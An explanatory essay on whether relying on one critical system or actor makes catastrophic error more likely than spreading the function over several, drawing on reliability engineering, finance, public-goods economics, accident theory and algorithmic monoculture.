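# Concentration versus diversification of risk: does relying on one critical system or actor make civilisation more vulnerable to catastrophic error?

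## The question and its terms

A society can rely on one system or decision-maker for a vital function, or it can spread that function over several. Engineers, investors, ecologists and political thinkers have each studied a version of this choice. More recently, writers on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's whole future, have asked whether civilisation's reliance on one critical system or actor makes a catastrophic error more or less likely.

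Suppose a town draws all its water from one well, which fails in one year out of ten. A neighbouring town has three wells, each just as unreliable and each big enough to supply everyone. If the wells fail independently, the second town runs out of water in about one year in a thousand. It has well failures more often than the first town, with at least one well out of order in roughly 27 years out of a hundred, but almost all of these failures only require repairs.

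Two small changes to the example weaken or reverse the advantage of having three wells. If a drought empties every well in the district one year in fifty, the three-well town runs dry about twenty times as often as before, and a fourth well would hardly help. If instead the danger is poisoning, and the town mixes the water from all its wells in one tank, one bad well makes everybody ill, so the town with three wells is worse off than the town with one.

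So we can conclude very little from the number of wells alone. The precise question is under what conditions a society is more likely to suffer an error too large to absorb if it relies on one system or actor for a vital function than if it relies on several.

"Single" can describe a system or an actor. A single system is something that many people depend on, such as a pumping station, a payment network or a variety of potato. A single actor, such as a water board, a central bank or a king, makes decisions for many people. One often exists without the other. A water board can choose to run twelve separate reservoirs, and a thousand farmers who have never met can all plant the same potato because it sells best. Breaking up a large firm adds little resilience if its successors keep buying from the same supplier.

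"Error" covers at least three things, which a town's water supply can illustrate. A service may stop, as when a pump breaks. A judgement may be wrong, as when the water board sets the safe limit for lead too high and nobody notices for years while the taps keep running. Or someone may misuse power, as when the board cuts off a district that voted against it. Spare pumps protect against a breakdown but don't correct the lead limit. A second adviser might catch that mistake, unless they learned the subject from the same faulty source. The town needs other people with enough power to resist a board that abuses its position, but each additional person with control over the water might abuse it too.

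It matters even more whether anyone can correct the error afterwards. A town that loses its water for a weekend can mend the pump and buy a better one. For errors like this, average loss is a sensible measure, and concentration has an advantage because one repair fixes the problem for everyone. A one per cent chance each year of such an error means losing about one weekend a century on average. If the error would end the town, the same yearly risk leaves it about a 37 per cent chance of surviving the century, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

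The possibility of irreversible error therefore changes how a society should organise its critical systems. A spare well that sits idle for decades looks wasteful when judged by average losses, but it may be worth its cost as insurance. A part of the system that survives elsewhere becomes very valuable because people can use it to rebuild the rest. Each additional actor who could commit an irreversible act alone also becomes more dangerous, because careful actors suffer the result of one actor's carelessness.

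### Terms

*Concentration* means that many people or functions depend on one or very few systems, suppliers or decision-makers, as when many hospitals buy a drug from the same factory. *Diversification* spreads the dependence over several systems or actors so that they are less likely to fail together, as when the hospitals buy from factories on different continents. A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure alone stops the whole system. A town with three wells still has one if all the wells feed the same water main.

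*Redundancy* means having more units than the task needs, so that others can take over when one fails. The safety and security glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) allows these units to be identical or diverse. Two identical pumps from the same factory batch are redundant, but a flaw in the batch can disable both. According to the glossary, a failed backup may also show no sign of failure until it is tested or needed in an emergency, so a town with two pumps may not know for years that only one works.

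Failures are *independent* when one unit failing does not change the chance that another fails. Light bulb failures in two distant houses are nearly independent. *Correlated failures* occur together more often than independence predicts, whatever the cause, as bad harvests do on two farms in one valley.

The reason is often a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or flaw disables several units at once, as when a flood disables both pumps. The IAEA lists design and manufacturing faults, maintenance errors, natural events and unintended knock-on effects among the possible causes. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), a manual for classifying equipment failures at American reactors, uses a narrower definition. Two or more components must fail, work poorly or carry a defect that would have made them fail on demand, and this must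 happen close enough together in time to put the safety task in doubt. The failures must fall within the defined boundary of the component. The components must also share both a cause and a "coupling mechanism", which is whatever exposes all of them to that cause. If a technician sets four valves wrongly, the wrong setting is the cause and the coupling mechanism is that the same technician services all four. Diversification works mainly by reducing the coupling, not by making technicians more careful.

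*On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, found no standard definition of the term but reported that such failures had occurred in virtually all complex technological systems that rely on redundancy. Their practical effect is less disputed. The University of Idaho's teaching text *Common cause failures* explains that a shared cause turns redundant parts back into a single point of failure, and that a reliability calculation that ignores this can dangerously understate the risk.

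A *monoculture* is a population of users, crops or decision-makers that all rely on the same or nearly the same design. Examples include a region of genetically identical banana plants and a city whose offices all run the same operating system. It can have thousands of owners and no one in charge, which makes it easy to mistake for a diversified system.

### Where the idea came from

The advice not to put all your eggs in one basket is much older than any theory of it. Two works from 1952 expressed it mathematically, and both showed its limits almost at once.

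Harry Markowitz argued in *Portfolio Selection* (1952) that investors should not simply maximise expected return, because that would mean putting everything into the security with the highest expected return, whereas spreading money is both common and sensible. He proposed that they also try to avoid variance, a measure of how widely returns scatter around their expected value. He argued that holding many securities cannot make the total return almost certain, because returns move together too much. Sixty railway securities diversify less well than a portfolio of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, since firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. He also accepted that one security might have so much higher a yield and so much lower a variance than all others that holding it alone would be best. In a later article, *Markowitz Revisited* (1976),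 he called the limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance". When holdings strongly tend to move together, the spread of possible results stays wide however many holdings there are.

A portfolio's return is a weighted sum of the returns on its shares, so a bad share loses only the money invested in it. Splitting money between two equally risky portfolios therefore never raises the variance. In the town with the mixing tank, however, one bad source spoils the whole supply. Applying the investor's rule to civilisation assumes that a failure in one part won't damage the rest, which societies cannot count on.

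In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes err. His simplest method feeds the same data to three identical machines and accepts the majority answer. Repeated voting holds errors down only if each basic part, including the voting device, errs less than one time in six. With worse parts, the output becomes less reliable at each stage until it is no better than a coin toss. Even with good parts, the machine cannot be more reliable than the last device, which delivers the result. Von Neumann could remove this limit by sending every signal along a bundle of lines, but his examples used bundles of around 20,000 lines, which he thought impractical with the components of his day.

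All of this assumes that errors occur independently. Von Neumann made that assumption for simplicity and said it would be much more realistic to assume that malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network. He also saw that dependence could arise inside a machine, because a network whose outputs feed back into its inputs may retain and repeat its errors instead of averaging them out.

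The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity, which makes them the extreme case of irreversible error. The essay *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* examines whether humanity could survive by separating its risks, even if each disaster remained just as likely. Its model is a butterfly species that lives in scattered meadows. A storm or disease can wipe out any one colony, but occasionally a stray butterfly reaches an empty meadow and resettles it. Colonies with no contact would die out one by one. The method therefore works only if disasters do not strike everywhere at once, survivors can resettle, and resettlement outpaces collapse.

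Separation also has to fit the particular danger. The essay imagines a different "safe city" for each kind of catastrophe. One built against pandemics would restrict the entry of people and goods, while one built against nuclear war would need food that grows without sunlight. Its author expects the approach to help at least somewhat against asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics, but doubts that it would work against an AI whose goals conflict with human ones. These are one writer's judgements rather than measurements, but they illustrate that independence is always relative to a hazard. Two cities could be separated well enough to stop a virus spreading between them and still both lose sunlight after a nuclear war.

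### What concentration buys

Concentration is common because it has benefits as well as risks. One large treatment works usually cleans a litre of water more cheaply than three small ones, and redundancy costs extra. Common standards also help, since fire crews from the next town are useful only if their hoses fit the hydrants. Concentration can also make better use of expertise. A town that can afford one excellent chemist may do better putting her in charge of all the water than dividing it among three mediocre ones. If the single system is sufficiently safer than any alternative, Markowitz's exception applies and diversifying increases the risk.

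The most important benefit of concentration for preventing catastrophe is that it can make restraint enforceable. If three landowners pump from the same underground reservoir, each gains by taking more, and together they can drain it. One board with the power to set a limit can stop them. Bostrom makes a similar argument for the whole world in his vulnerable world hypothesis. *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft*, a short guide to his work, summarises his argument that innovation proceeds largely by trial and error and creates increasingly catastrophic risks, and that people can now destroy civilisation without having a reliable way to avoid doing so. If this is right, it is a reason for much stronger global governance and surveillance.

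The same power to restrain can also be misused, a danger Bostrom himself discusses. In a forum exchange about *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his argument, the essay's author conceded that Bostrom claims only to offer a reason that other reasons may outweigh, but rejected even that narrower claim. Much of the disagreement over whether to build advanced AI in one project or several concerns this trade-off between restraint and abuse.

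### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models show exactly what follows from stated assumptions. Von Neumann's limit of one error in six, for example, can be derived without testing a real machine. But no model can show how strongly the failures of actual pumps or ministers are correlated. Controlled experiments can measure such correlations directly when the right answer is known, for instance by giving several programming teams or AI models the same task and counting how often they make the same mistake. However, these experiments use small tasks in which mistakes harm no one.

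Outages of real infrastructure provide the missing scale and expose dependencies that no designer had noticed. But people survived every one of these outages to report on it, so they are only indirect evidence about irreversible error. An outage at a large provider also doesn't show how often a dozen small providers would have failed in its place. Ecology and agriculture provide enough irreversible losses to count, including local extinctions. The analogy to civilisation is weak, however, because human actors can copy a rival's design or sign treaties, unlike other species.

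Political history includes cases where one ruler decided questions of life and death and cases where a group did. These cases are few, they differ in many ways besides the number of people deciding, and historians already know how they ended when they choose them. The record of AI services and developers is the most directly relevant to current worries about dependence on AI, but it is short, and much of it comes from the AI companies themselves.

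When a kind of catastrophe has never happened, there is no data on how often it occurs under different arrangements. We can only use arguments to establish what would have to be true for one arrangement to be safer than another. *In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2022) argues that the field's existing approaches are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase harm. One difficulty it names is the danger of exceptional actions taken to prevent catastrophe. Giving one actor great power for the sake of safety would be such an action.

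## Models of systems whose parts fail

Markowitz's limit on diversification has a short exact form when all the risks are alike. Suppose a society spreads its dependence equally over n risks, each with variance σ². Every pair has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 when two risks are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average result is then

σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

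The formula comes from adding n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n². The term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks as n grows, but the separate ρ term stays the same. If the risks are unrelated, a hundred of them have one hundredth of the variance of a single risk. If ρ is 0.2, ten of them still have 28 per cent of it, a hundred have 20.8 per cent, and no number of risks can bring it below 20 per cent. Ten risks with a correlation of 0.1 have 19 per cent, which is less than any number of risks with a correlation of 0.2. After the first few units, a society usually gains more by making the units less alike than by adding more of them.

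The chance of a total loss depends on how the units combine, and variance does not measure it. A *parallel system*, such as a town that can live on any one of its wells, fails only if all its units fail. A *series system*, such as a chain, fails if any one of its units fails. If n units fail independently, each with probability p, a parallel system fails with probability pⁿ. A series system fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because it survives only if every unit survives. Adding units therefore makes a parallel system less likely to fail and a series system more likely to fail.

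The parallel formula matters in practice because it lets engineers claim a reliability they could never observe. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of aviation regulation, gives the example of a part that fails with probability 0.0001 over some period. Two of them in parallel fail with probability 0.00000001, a ten-thousandfold improvement on paper without extra laboratory tests. The American aviation regulator requires that safety-critical elements of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours. Nobody can run a test for that long, so manufacturers calculate the failure rate by multiplying the probabilities for individual parts.

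The same equipment can be parallel for one kind of error and series for another. Three smoke detectors might each miss 10 per cent of fires and mistake 1 per cent of puffs of steam for a fire. If any one of them can trigger an evacuation, they miss 0.1 per cent of fires but react to about 3 per cent of the steam. If all three must agree, they almost never react to steam but miss 27 per cent of fires. If two of the three must agree, they miss 2.8 per cent of fires and react to 0.03 per cent of the steam. The best rule depends on which mistake is harder to undo. In a missile-warning system, an extra sensor can add another way to start a nuclear war. According to Downer, the political scientist Scott Sagan found that false indications from safety devices and backups in the American system had nearly triggered such wars.

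### A hundred towns

Suppose a hundred towns buy their electricity from one supplier, which fails in one year out of a hundred and cuts off all of them. Now suppose instead that ten equally unreliable suppliers serve ten towns each and cannot cover for one another. Both arrangements cut off an average of one town a year, but the chances of a catastrophe differ enormously, depending on what counts as a catastrophe.

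| What counts as a catastrophe | One supplier | Ten independent suppliers | Ten suppliers, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hundred towns lose power | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% |
| At least twenty towns lose power | 1% | 0.43% | 0.45% |
| Any town loses power | 1% | 9.6% | 8.7% |

If failures were independent, all ten suppliers would fail in the same year about once in 10²⁰ years, or billions of times the age of the universe. That figure is not credible for real power companies. In the last column, a tenth of each supplier's failures come from a cause that strikes all of them, such as a solar storm. The chance of losing every town is then about 0.1 per cent, and it would stay there even if the suppliers eliminated all their other faults. Adding more than two suppliers hardly helps either. Two suppliers with fifty towns each would cut the chance of total loss to 0.108 per cent,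 so the other eight reduce it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Diversification instead increases the risk when any single failure is a catastrophe. If the suppliers stored a virus instead of generating electricity, and a leak from any one store infected all hundred towns, ten stores would carry a risk of 9.6 per cent a year. The chance of surviving a century would fall from 37 per cent with one store to about one in 23,000 with ten. Correlation between failures would help slightly, because it would concentrate them in fewer years.

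A single, better-funded supplier would not have to be safer than each of the ten to match their average loss. To match their risk of losing every town, it would have to be about ten times safer if a tenth of failures are shared, and impossibly safe if failures are independent. If the society can absorb the loss of ten towns but not of twenty, being a little more than twice as safe is enough. A single virus store could be almost nine times less safe than each of the ten and still match them.

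Money might buy a tenfold improvement in reliability, but it would be hard to prove. An observer relying only on a supplier's record would need to see about three thousand years without failure to be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in a thousand years. Splitting the budget among ten suppliers could also make each one less reliable. If each were five times as likely to fail as the single supplier, and a tenth of failures were still shared, the chance of losing every town would be half as high, but five towns would lose power in an average year instead of one.

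### Shared causes

The reliability of a parallel system depends on how likely a single cause is to disable all its parts, and two aviation accidents show how badly engineers can misjudge this. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747, which can fly relatively safely on one engine, lost all four over the Indian Ocean when volcanic ash clogged them. They restarted only once the aircraft had descended out of the ash cloud. Downer recounts that the industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The other two engines still gave enough thrust, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, a failure the industry had also considered practically impossible.

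These accidents call for different remedies. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures with a common external cause from cascading failures, where one failure induces the next. A different kind of engine might have withstood the ash better. On the DC-10, distance or armour between the hydraulic lines would have helped more. Neither remedy would have saved the Ariane 5 rocket that broke up in 1996. Its guidance computer and an identical backup had both shut down because the same number was too big for their software.

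Engineers cannot list every shared cause in advance, so they often estimate the total weight of those causes instead. In the *beta-factor model* they assume that a share β of each unit's failures strikes all the units at once, while the remaining 1 − β strikes them independently. Two units then fail together with a probability of about

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose a standby generator fails to start on 2 per cent of occasions. Two independent generators would both fail on 0.04 per cent of occasions, but with a β of 5 per cent they would both fail on about 0.14 per cent, more than three times as often. Four generators would all fail on 0.000016 per cent of occasions if they were independent and on 0.1 per cent with the same β, more than six thousand times as often. In the example of the towns, β was 10 per cent, which gives a correlation of almost exactly 0.1 between any two suppliers. β therefore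 sets a floor for the same reason as ρ does in the variance formula.

In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen recount that the nuclear industry led the development of these methods. They date the earliest guideline to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The beta-factor model is simple to use because it needs only one additional number, but it is crude for larger groups, where a real cause may disable only three of six units. Engineers have developed more detailed models for such cases.

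The worst known failure of standby generators happened at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami more than twice as high as the operator had planned for flooded the site, including the basements where many of the generators stood. Two air-cooled generators in a separate building stayed dry, but the water ruined the switchgear that carried their power to the reactors. Only one generator, an air-cooled machine at reactor 6, kept supplying power. It saved reactors 5 and 6, but the fuel in reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

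No β estimated from routine start-up tests would have predicted this, because β averages over many causes, most of them minor, such as a bad batch of fuel or a badly trained mechanic. In a flood that high at that site, nearly all the generators fail together. Analysts therefore have to model known hazards such as floods separately and use β for the remaining causes. A few generators in a dry place with dry switchgear might have prevented the meltdowns, while adding a dozen more in the same basements would have made no difference.

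### Failures that spread

The beta-factor model assumes that the shared cause of failure comes from outside. In many systems, however, failure spreads through the links between units, and those links are useful because they also carry help. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models this for banks that lend to one another. In the model, each bank also owes money to outsiders, such as depositors and employees, whom it must pay before other banks. A bank that cannot pay in full defaults, which leaves its creditors with less money to pay their own debts.

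"Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks" compares networks in which all banks have the same total debts. These include a complete network, where each bank borrows equally from every other, and a ring, where each borrows from only one neighbour. If a is a bank's normal income and v is what it owes outsiders, then n banks together have n(a − v) to spare, which is the critical threshold. When one bank suffers a loss below this threshold, the complete network is the safest and the ring the most fragile, provided the banks owe one another enough for failure to spread. When the loss is above the threshold, every bank in the complete network fails, making it as fragile as the ring, and networks made of weakly connected groups do better.

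In a simple example, ten banks each have a million to spare and owe one another large debts. One of them loses eight million. In a complete network, where every bank owes every other, its own spare million absorbs part of the loss, the other nine banks lose about 780,000 each, and none of those nine fails. In a ring, where each bank owes only the next, the remaining seven million falls on a single creditor, which passes on six, and seven banks fail in total before the loss is absorbed. A loss of twelve million would exceed the ten million that all the banks together can spare, and every bank in the complete network would fail. If the banks formed two unconnected groups of five, only five would fail.

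But dividing the network causes more failures after the smaller loss of eight million. One bank fails in the complete network and five fail in the divided one, because five banks do not have enough to spare to absorb the loss. After the loss of twelve million, the stricken bank's depositors and other outside creditors lose two million in the complete network and seven million in the divided one. Counting failed banks, as the model does, therefore makes division look better than it is for depositors.

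If several banks suffer losses at once, the threshold for each loss is n(a − v) divided by the number of banks hit. Two simultaneous losses of six million would therefore bring down the complete network in the example, although either loss alone would leave nine banks standing. Correlated shocks are especially dangerous to a dense network because they use up the reserves that banks need to absorb each other's losses.

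This result may not hold outside banking, because it depends on debt contracts, under which a bank either pays in full or defaults. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in networks where effects simply add up, a ring is as stable as any other regular arrangement. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, finds the same trade-off between sharing risk and being exposed to more of it, though the details vary with the model and the type of contract. It also reports a result in which complete connection is best if shocks are mostly small, and no connection is best if large ones are likely. People worried mainly about the end of civilisation are worried about large shocks, so these results give them a reason to favour barriers that would look wasteful in a decade without such shocks.

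### When people are among the parts

When the parts of a system are people, each may make less effort because others can do the same job. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined how the supply of a public good, which everyone enjoys whoever pays for it, depends on what each person contributes. Economists had usually added the contributions together, but Hirshleifer described other possibilities. The supply of a *weakest-link* good equals the smallest contribution. His example was a low-lying island where each owner builds the dyke along his own piece of coast, so the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. The supply of a *best-shot* good equals the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough for everyone.

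Weakest-link goods are the social version of series systems, and best-shot goods are the social version of parallel ones. But people's incentives can offset the weakness of a series system and remove the redundancy of a parallel one. On the island, anyone who skimps on his own dyke floods himself too, and nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour. Each person therefore has a reason to match the lowest dyke he expects others to build, whether that is two metres or nothing. With the vaccine, every laboratory would rather let another pay. Once one seems likely to succeed, the others can save their money, which leaves the society dependent on a single laboratory. The redundancy may disappear unless someone deliberately pays for backups.

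*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in experiments where players contributed in turn. As the theory predicted, players free rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. Weakest-link systems still become dangerous when some members lack the means or the judgement to do their part. The unilateralist's curse has this weakest-link structure, because any one of many well-meaning actors can do harm alone by misjudging an act.

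Sagan applied a similar argument to security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about the rush to add guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways more guards could reduce security. A new guard may be working for the attackers. Guards may slacken because they expect their colleagues to notice what they miss, which he called social shirking. And an organisation that feels better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation. The guards form a parallel system against an intruder whom any one of them can stop, but a series system against treason if one insider is enough to open the gate.

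The argument shows that extra guards *can* backfire, but Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that whether they do depends on numbers nobody has published. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards give the best protection, at 84 per cent, and six give none. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. Protection then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines only slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100 per cent and stays there for any force of plausible size.

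Bunn also gave reasons why more guards could make each one *more* effective. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force can also require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a disaster, and it can better withstand a traitor in its ranks. He suggested measuring the effect in mock attacks, but warned that guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a security force in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. But the modeller chooses the shirking rate in a simulation, so it does not supply the measurement Bunn suggested.

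### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a broader case against redundancy after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, however careful the operators are. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties he blamed. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly changes many others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal". He thought safety devices often made matters worse because the added parts create more possible interactions.

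In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The booster joint that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had two rubber seals, called O-rings. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) reports that the failure of the main ring led to the failure of the backup. Having a backup had also helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe. This is close to Sagan's overcompensation, and it means that redundancy can raise p as well as the correlation.

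Backups also need something to switch them on. When an airliner's engine fails, other equipment has to detect the failure, cut the fuel and adjust the rudder. Downer points out that manufacturers cannot keep duplicating this equipment, since each duplicate would need another device to choose between the two. At some point the system depends on a single part working. Von Neumann had met the same limit in the last device of his voting machines.

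Researchers at Berkeley doubted that accidents were as unavoidable as Perrow believed. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time aboard American aircraft carriers, where young and mostly inexperienced crews land jets on a moving deck among fuel and live bombs, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. They attributed the carriers' safety to constant retraining and to letting the people closest to a danger act on it. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop flight operations when he sees a serious problem, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong. When the navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks visibly increased. Downer notes that these researchers regarded redundancy as one of the main strategies of reliable organisations and criticised managers who cut it for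 efficiency.

Leveson and colleagues think both sides misapplied Perrow's terms. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, and ranked mining much lower. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while mining has historically been very dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were by how often they failed, which would make his argument circular. The carriers and air traffic control, on the other hand, are not tightly coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart for mistakes to be corrected in time, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. The Berkeley findings are therefore weak evidence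 that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe.

Perrow's warning about redundancy largely holds up in this dispute, but his conclusion that accidents in complex systems are inevitable does not. Leveson and colleagues reject that conclusion because redundancy is only one way to make a system safer and, in their view, among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, or couple the parts more loosely so that there is time to stop a fault from spreading. They often choose tight coupling anyway because loosely coupled designs tend to be less efficient.

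## Models of actors who copy, race or act alone

Banks, employers and governments watch one another and adjust, so unlike pumps, they can choose to become more alike. Their choices determine how many separate systems a society has, how similar those systems are and how much care goes into each. Even when every actor chooses sensibly, the combined result can endanger them all.

### Banks that diversify in the same way

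A bank that spreads its money over more kinds of investment is less likely to fail. But *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that this can make many banks more likely to fail at once. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) restates Wagner's model with formulas that make the effect easy to calculate.

Suppose one bank lends only to farmers and another only to hotels. Each set of loans is equally likely to end up worth anything from 0 to 100, and the two values are independent. A bank fails if its loans are worth less than 10. Each bank then has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. Each bank can reduce its own risk of failing by swapping some of its loans for some of the other's.

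| Share of its loans each bank exchanges | A given bank fails | Exactly one bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| One fifth | 3.13% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| One half | 2% | 0% | 2% |

After exchanging half their loans, the banks hold identical portfolios, so if one fails, both do. If the farm loans are worth 2 and the hotel loans 30, the exchange saves the farmers' bank, because both banks then hold 16 and survive. But if the farm loans are worth 2 and the hotel loans only 15, both banks hold 8.5 and fail, though the hotels' bank would have survived on its own.

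The best arrangement for society depends on how much worse a double failure is than a single one. If it is ten times as bad, exchanging one fifth does the least expected harm of the three. Each bank would still choose one half, because each wants to minimise its own chance of failing and doesn't bear the full cost of a banking crisis. If a double failure is more than 82 times as bad, even a small exchange does more harm than good. Wagner likewise concludes that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low when a crisis adds costs of its own.

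Beale, Rand, Battey and colleagues (2011) studied the same conflict with more banks and assets in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. They suggest that a regulator should encourage banks to diversify in different ways. With twenty kinds of loan to choose from, each bank can hold several and still share few of them with other banks.

Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's mathematics but dispute the conclusion. An equal exchange leaves the two banks' combined loans unchanged, so the chance that those loans are worth less than 20 in total is 2 per cent with or without the exchange. Regulators who use value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability, therefore have no reason in this model to discourage diversification. The objection works if a bank with money to spare will rescue the other. If each bank has to survive on its own,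 the combined total doesn't show whether one bank fails or both.

Sharing suppliers does not always create this problem. If two hospitals buy a drug from the same two factories, and either factory can supply both hospitals, patients go without only when both factories fail. The banks are in more danger because a large enough loss on one asset can outweigh a modest return on the other.

### One algorithm for every employer

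Employers who rank job applicants with the same software form a monoculture, so one flaw can mislead all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers who share an algorithm can make worse decisions even when the algorithm works as intended and is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. Social welfare is the combined quality of the two people hired.

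The firm that chooses first does best with the most accurate ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list. Its own recruiter would rank the candidates independently and might correct the algorithm's mistakes. Under several standard assumptions about ranking errors, this independent ranking leads to a better hire on average if the recruiter is as accurate as the algorithm. A firm whose rival already uses the algorithm will therefore adopt it only if the algorithm is sufficiently more accurate than a recruiter.

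Suppose a hiring algorithm improves until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a human recruiter. A firm that uses a recruiter does better if its rival uses one too, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available. Two firms with recruiters therefore do better than two firms with the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm gains by adopting it whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than before it existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

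The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and two firms, the combined quality of the people hired falls by about 4 per cent. With four candidates and three firms, each firm's average result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect disappears in one standard ranking model, and a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. A near-perfect algorithm would also benefit everyone.

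*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. But the limit applies to average losses when the market is working normally, so it reveals little about what happens when a shared algorithm fails badly.

### Whether one ensemble can replace many algorithms

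Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). A common objection is that a shared algorithm could shut some people out of work altogether. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A candidate who comes second at one firm can be the next firm's first choice. A single algorithm might be biased against a whole group, but they find no general reason to expect one algorithm to exclude more groups than many would.

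This defence depends on each job going to one person and each person taking only one job. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would leave more people without film awards, because every jury can choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice for later work. If every hospital used the same program to read scans, all of them could miss the same tumour. A fixed number of jobs limits how many people are left without one, but nothing similar would limit how many mistakes the hospitals made.

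They also reject objections based on agency. For instance, a single algorithm gives applicants one target to manipulate, but applicants facing many algorithms might still find it worthwhile to concentrate on one.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that separate algorithms can gather more information. In one of their models, 1,000 people choose in turn between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, they may abandon it for good. When the people are split into groups that don't see one another's results, the whole population's records show more often which option is better. Hedden and Raghavan proved that this holds generally if the sequence of choices is long enough.

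They answer that one system can contain the diversity of many. An ensemble could average every firm's estimate of a candidate and give all the firms the result. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, in which each firm's estimates had independent errors. The ensemble selected slightly better candidates than the separate algorithms did, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse than both. The ensemble had an advantage because it used all the estimates in every decision, while each separate firm used only its own.

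These simulations assume that someone has already produced the independent estimates. Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether producing them is practical. A firm that wanted to combine the opinions of many hiring managers would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. One employer might give personality tests and another might read applicants' social media posts, but a central designer might decide that neither source was worth adding.

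Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because an employer can profit by hiring good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. This incentive is weaker for rare catastrophes, because an organisation that maintains a second way of forecasting floods may pay for it for decades without any measurable benefit. If everyone uses the combined forecast, each contributor may also prefer that others pay for the independent work.

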